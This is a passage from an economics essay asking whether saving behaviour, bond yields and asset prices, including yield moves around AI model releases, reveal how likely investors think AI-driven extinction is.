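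Jakob estimated that something like tens of millions of people would have to change their behaviour before interest rates moved. He put annual saving at between a quarter and a third of world output, which was then around $100 trillion. A billionaire who spent $1 billion over five years would consume $200 million a year, less than a thousandth of 1% of that saving.

Traders who become convinced that extinction is near may also stop trading. One commenter observed that a bond trader who expects extinction within five years might sensibly resign and live on their retirement savings, and their beliefs would then hardly affect bond prices. Another suggested that they might leave to work on reducing the risk. Halperin, an economist, did something similar. He told the Future of Life Institute that he was substantially more bullish about transformative AI than markets were and now spent at least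 half his time on the economics of AI.

People who want to prevent extinction could also borrow at low rates to fund causes such as AI safety now, which Chow and colleagues proposed under the name "impatient philanthropy". It contrasts with Trammell's patient philanthropy, in which donors who care equally about all times invest their money for many years and give later. Donors who think extinction is more likely than market prices imply have more reason to give soon. This plan doesn't depend on anyone else becoming alarmed, so a fast takeoff would not undermine it. If the research succeeds and humanity survives, the donor has to repay the loan, but the money will have served its purpose.

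When asked whether people should borrow for this purpose, Yudkowsky said they should wait until AI was more obviously close, long-term loans were available, and there was something useful to do with the money. Another commenter argued that altruists should prefer to have money in scenarios where AI arrives late, because their spending would have more time to help make it safe. Neither plan would do much to correct the bond market, since even several billion dollars of borrowing would be tiny compared with the market for US government bonds.

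### If ordinary savers ignore the risk

When savers respond to extinction risk by spending more, interest rates rise even if no trader bets on the rise. A trader who foresees this response can short bonds early and profit when savers act, and the bet makes some of the rise happen sooner. The objection that traders can't benefit from foreseeing extinction is then weak, provided savers act soon enough for the trader to enjoy the money.

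But savers may not respond, even if many of them tell pollsters they are worried. They may think changing their plans isn't worth the trouble, or leave their savings to a pension fund that plans for its members to grow old. Then only traders could put the risk into prices. They would have to sell bonds to people who were happy to keep buying them, and maintain the bet until the end even if those people never changed their minds. Traders therefore have less reason to bet when prices depend on them alone than when savers are going to push rates up anyway.

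## What saving behaviour and bond yields show

No large population has ever expected extinction and left a record of how it saved. The closest evidence comes from individuals who learned that they would probably live longer or shorter lives than they had thought.

### When people expect to live longer or die sooner

Malawi's government began offering free AIDS drugs in 2004, and the drugs reached some rural clinics several years before others. Baranov and Kohler, in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, followed the same rural adults from 2006, before the drugs reached their area, to 2010. They compared changes among people who lived near a treatment clinic with changes among people farther away. Living about 3 kilometres from a clinic instead of 9 made people 10 percentage points more likely to report having any savings. People who lived closer also spent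 more on their children's schooling.

Better health doesn't seem to explain this. Only 4% of the sample had HIV, the effect was about as large among people without it, and reported earnings did not change. But people's beliefs about their risk of dying did change. Before the drugs arrived, respondents put their chance of dying within five years at 39% on average, although the true figure for people in their late thirties was about 10%. Living six kilometres closer to treatment made them expect to live about six years longer. Baranov and Kohler calculate that each extra year of life expectancy raised the share of income saved by 0.2 percentage points.

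The result could have been the opposite, because a longer life can mean more years of earning and less need to save, as well as a longer retirement to save for. If the same ratio held for fear of extinction, someone who came to expect ten fewer years of life would save two percentage points less of their income. If everyone did, global saving would fall by roughly 6% to 8%. This is a large extrapolation from Malawian farmers who earned about $81 a year from their labour, especially as the survey counted only money, not land or livestock.

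An experiment gives cleaner evidence that beliefs about survival affect investment. People in places like Malawi often underestimate their chances of survival, so Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, gave information about mortality risks to randomly chosen Malawians aged 45 and over. A year later, those who received the information were investing more in agriculture than those who did not.

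Huntington's disease provides a test in the other direction. It is an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60, and genetic testing can reveal it decades earlier. Chow and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, who found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The farming and college results show that people plan differently when they expect a shorter life, but not that interest rates would rise. Someone who gives up on college or a bigger herd is investing less, and may no longer need a loan. If borrowing falls along with saving, rates could go either way, which was Yudkowsky's point about demand collapsing. The Malawian savings data bear more directly on the supply of loans, as does an American survey by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), also cited by Chow and colleagues.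 In that survey, people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after adjustment for attitude to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic position.

A parent who expects to die young may still save for the children, but extinction would leave no heirs. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) therefore treats having children as a partial hedge against individual mortality but not against extinction. People may also save for a funeral, which extinction would make unnecessary. For both reasons, extinction risk should discourage saving more than an equal risk of individual death. But the same paper points out that extinction may seem distant and speculative, and so be easier to ignore. Death was much more familiar to the Malawians in the survey, who typically attended three funerals a month.

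The financial system carries on after an individual death, too. One farmer who saves less has no noticeable effect on interest rates, but if everyone tried to save less at once, rates would rise. Studies of individuals can therefore show that people want to save less, but not how far rates would have to rise to balance saving and borrowing again.

### Fear of nuclear war

The Cold War exposed whole populations to the same danger. In a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, those who thought nuclear war more likely tended to save less (Russett and Slemrod, 1993). Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where more people feared a war (Slemrod, 1990). Chow and colleagues, who review this research, write at one point that fear went with a higher saving rate. That appears to be a slip, since the 1993 study is called *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased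 Personal Savings*.

The direction of the result fits the theory, but Chow and colleagues rightly call the evidence tentative. The nineteen countries differ in many things besides fear of war, including their pension systems, and people who worry about war may differ in other ways from people who don't. Nuclear war could also destroy a saver's house, bank and currency while leaving the saver alive, which is a reason to spend now that has nothing to do with extinction. Fear of surviving in poverty has the opposite effect, because it leads people to save more as a precaution.

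Asset prices from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war, have the same problem. Finer (2021) used intelligence assessments, secret at the time, to measure how exposed American companies' headquarters were to the missiles in Cuba. Shares in the more exposed companies fell further. Fear of extinction can't explain that difference, because the location of a company's headquarters wouldn't matter if everybody died. Investors must have been thinking about a war that some companies and shareholders would survive.

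Burdekin and Siklos (2022) collected daily share prices from Canada, Mexico and the United States, and concluded that investors saw only a very small risk of nuclear weapons being used. They may be right, but prices would also have barely changed if investors had ignored any future without survivors. We therefore can't tell from stable prices whether investors thought extinction was unlikely or thought it was irrelevant to prices.

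Bond yields from the Cuban missile crisis would not help much in showing whether investors feared extinction. The United States did not yet issue inflation-linked bonds, so only nominal yields exist. A war that people survive tends to bring inflation and heavy government borrowing, which raise nominal yields, while a rush into safe assets lowers them. Yields could therefore have risen in October 1962 because of expected inflation alone, or fallen even if investors feared extinction.

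### The level of real yields since 2022

Inflation-linked bonds remove one of these difficulties in the case of AI. The thirty-year real yield in the United States was 1.6% both at the end of 2022 and on 10 May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used that figure as evidence that investors did not expect AGI within twenty years. Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates on the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026).

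A higher yield would be hard to interpret because yields also rise for other reasons. A central bank fighting inflation can raise real yields for years, and a government with large deficits has to offer higher yields to sell its bonds. Companies building data centres compete with governments for the same savings. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Such spending could push up rates even if no investor expected extinction or 30% growth.

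Much besides expected growth and extinction risk affects real rates. Chow and colleagues compared professional growth forecasts with real rates in up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would add a third of a point to real rates, which is too little for anyone to detect from the level alone.

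### What happened around AI releases

Studying many short periods around AI news avoids part of this problem, because inflation reports and budget disputes should not systematically coincide with AI news. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and also from 15 before to 15 after. Where these windows overlapped, they used a regression to divide the daily changes between the releases.

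Nominal and inflation-linked bond yields both fell around the releases of AI models. The average decline exceeded a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after a release. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To check whether this could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that changes as extreme as the real ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time, gave weaker results.

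The pattern was clearer when the releases were grouped by what they seemed to reveal about AI progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median predicted date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only around the 17 where the date moved earlier. Dropping any single release made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three removed the statistical significance.

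The 2023 argument implies that news of faster progress should instead have raised yields. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both.

"Extreme outcome" covers both extinction and an abundance so complete that assets no longer matter to anyone. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) called these "doom" and "bliss" in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an early version of the study. Both make a future dollar worthless, so a fall in yields might mean that investors came to see either doom or bliss as less likely.

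The latest version shows that changes in the odds of doom or bliss can't explain all of the movement in bond prices, though they could explain part of it. Suppose the chance of doom or bliss before a certain date falls from 10% to 5%, and nothing else changes. A nominal bond and an inflation-linked bond due on that date should both rise in price by about 5.6%, leaving the ratio between their prices unchanged. But at longer maturities, nominal bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones.

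Two further calculations suggest that it was not a large part. Multiplying the model's estimate by 30 releases gives a fall of 2.9 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. Unless news on other days offset this fall, investors in 2022 would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, which implies at least a 59% chance of doom or bliss within thirty years. Real yields at the time were too low to make that plausible.

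Share prices also give no support to the idea that each release made investors much less afraid of extinction. By the formula given earlier, a fall of 0.098 percentage points in annual extinction risk would raise the price of a share that costs fifty times its dividend by about 5%. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved around the releases much as it did around random dates, apart from brief departures early in the window. Lower expected profits could have cancelled the gain.

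The sample also ends in December 2025, before the surge of public concern about extinction in September 2026. And a model release is mostly news about what AI can do, so investors might react differently to news that made extinction seem more likely.

### Why faster AI progress might lower yields

Several explanations of the fall don't involve extinction. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, an analysis by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that households worried about losing their jobs to AI save more. The firm's calculation implies that, excluding AI release days, yields would have risen two percentage points over the period it studied, about one point more than they did.

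Kung, Lustig and Paron offer a different explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt easier to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this, since the price of insurance against an American default mostly did not move around the releases.

Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run or modify freely, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to be harder to control. Either belief would raise yields, so this result also leaves unclear whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

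The economist Caleb Maresca has shown in two papers that the distribution of the gains from AI can matter as much as their size. The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that AI will take over workers' jobs and that their income will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand.

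In the model, all this saving raises the one-year interest rate to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race, although more saving might be expected to lower rates. Households accept a poor return on productive capital because owning it also secures them a larger share of AI labour. They give up that advantage if they lend the money out, so lenders demand much more interest. Chow and colleagues' high rate has the opposite cause, which is that people want to save less.

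Maresca's second paper reaches the opposite conclusion about rates. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, describes an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who depend on wages and hold safe bonds may become poorer even as the economy booms, and they will accept a very low return for safety.

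The two models predict opposite directions for interest rates because they rest on different assumptions about who gains from AI and how. Neither result depends on extinction, so investors could believe either model while also fearing extinction. If they believed the second, the resulting downward pressure on yields could hide the upward pressure from their fear of extinction.

The larger the downward pull on yields, the more fear of extinction it could hide. Maresca finds that the effect on yields is small at every maturity, even if people adopt AI quickly. A fall of a third of a percentage point would be enough to hide a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, and a fall of about 2.3 points would be needed to hide a 50% chance. Low yields are therefore poor evidence that investors consider AI safe, but somewhat better evidence that they don't consider extinction likely, provided that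 savers who did would act on that belief.
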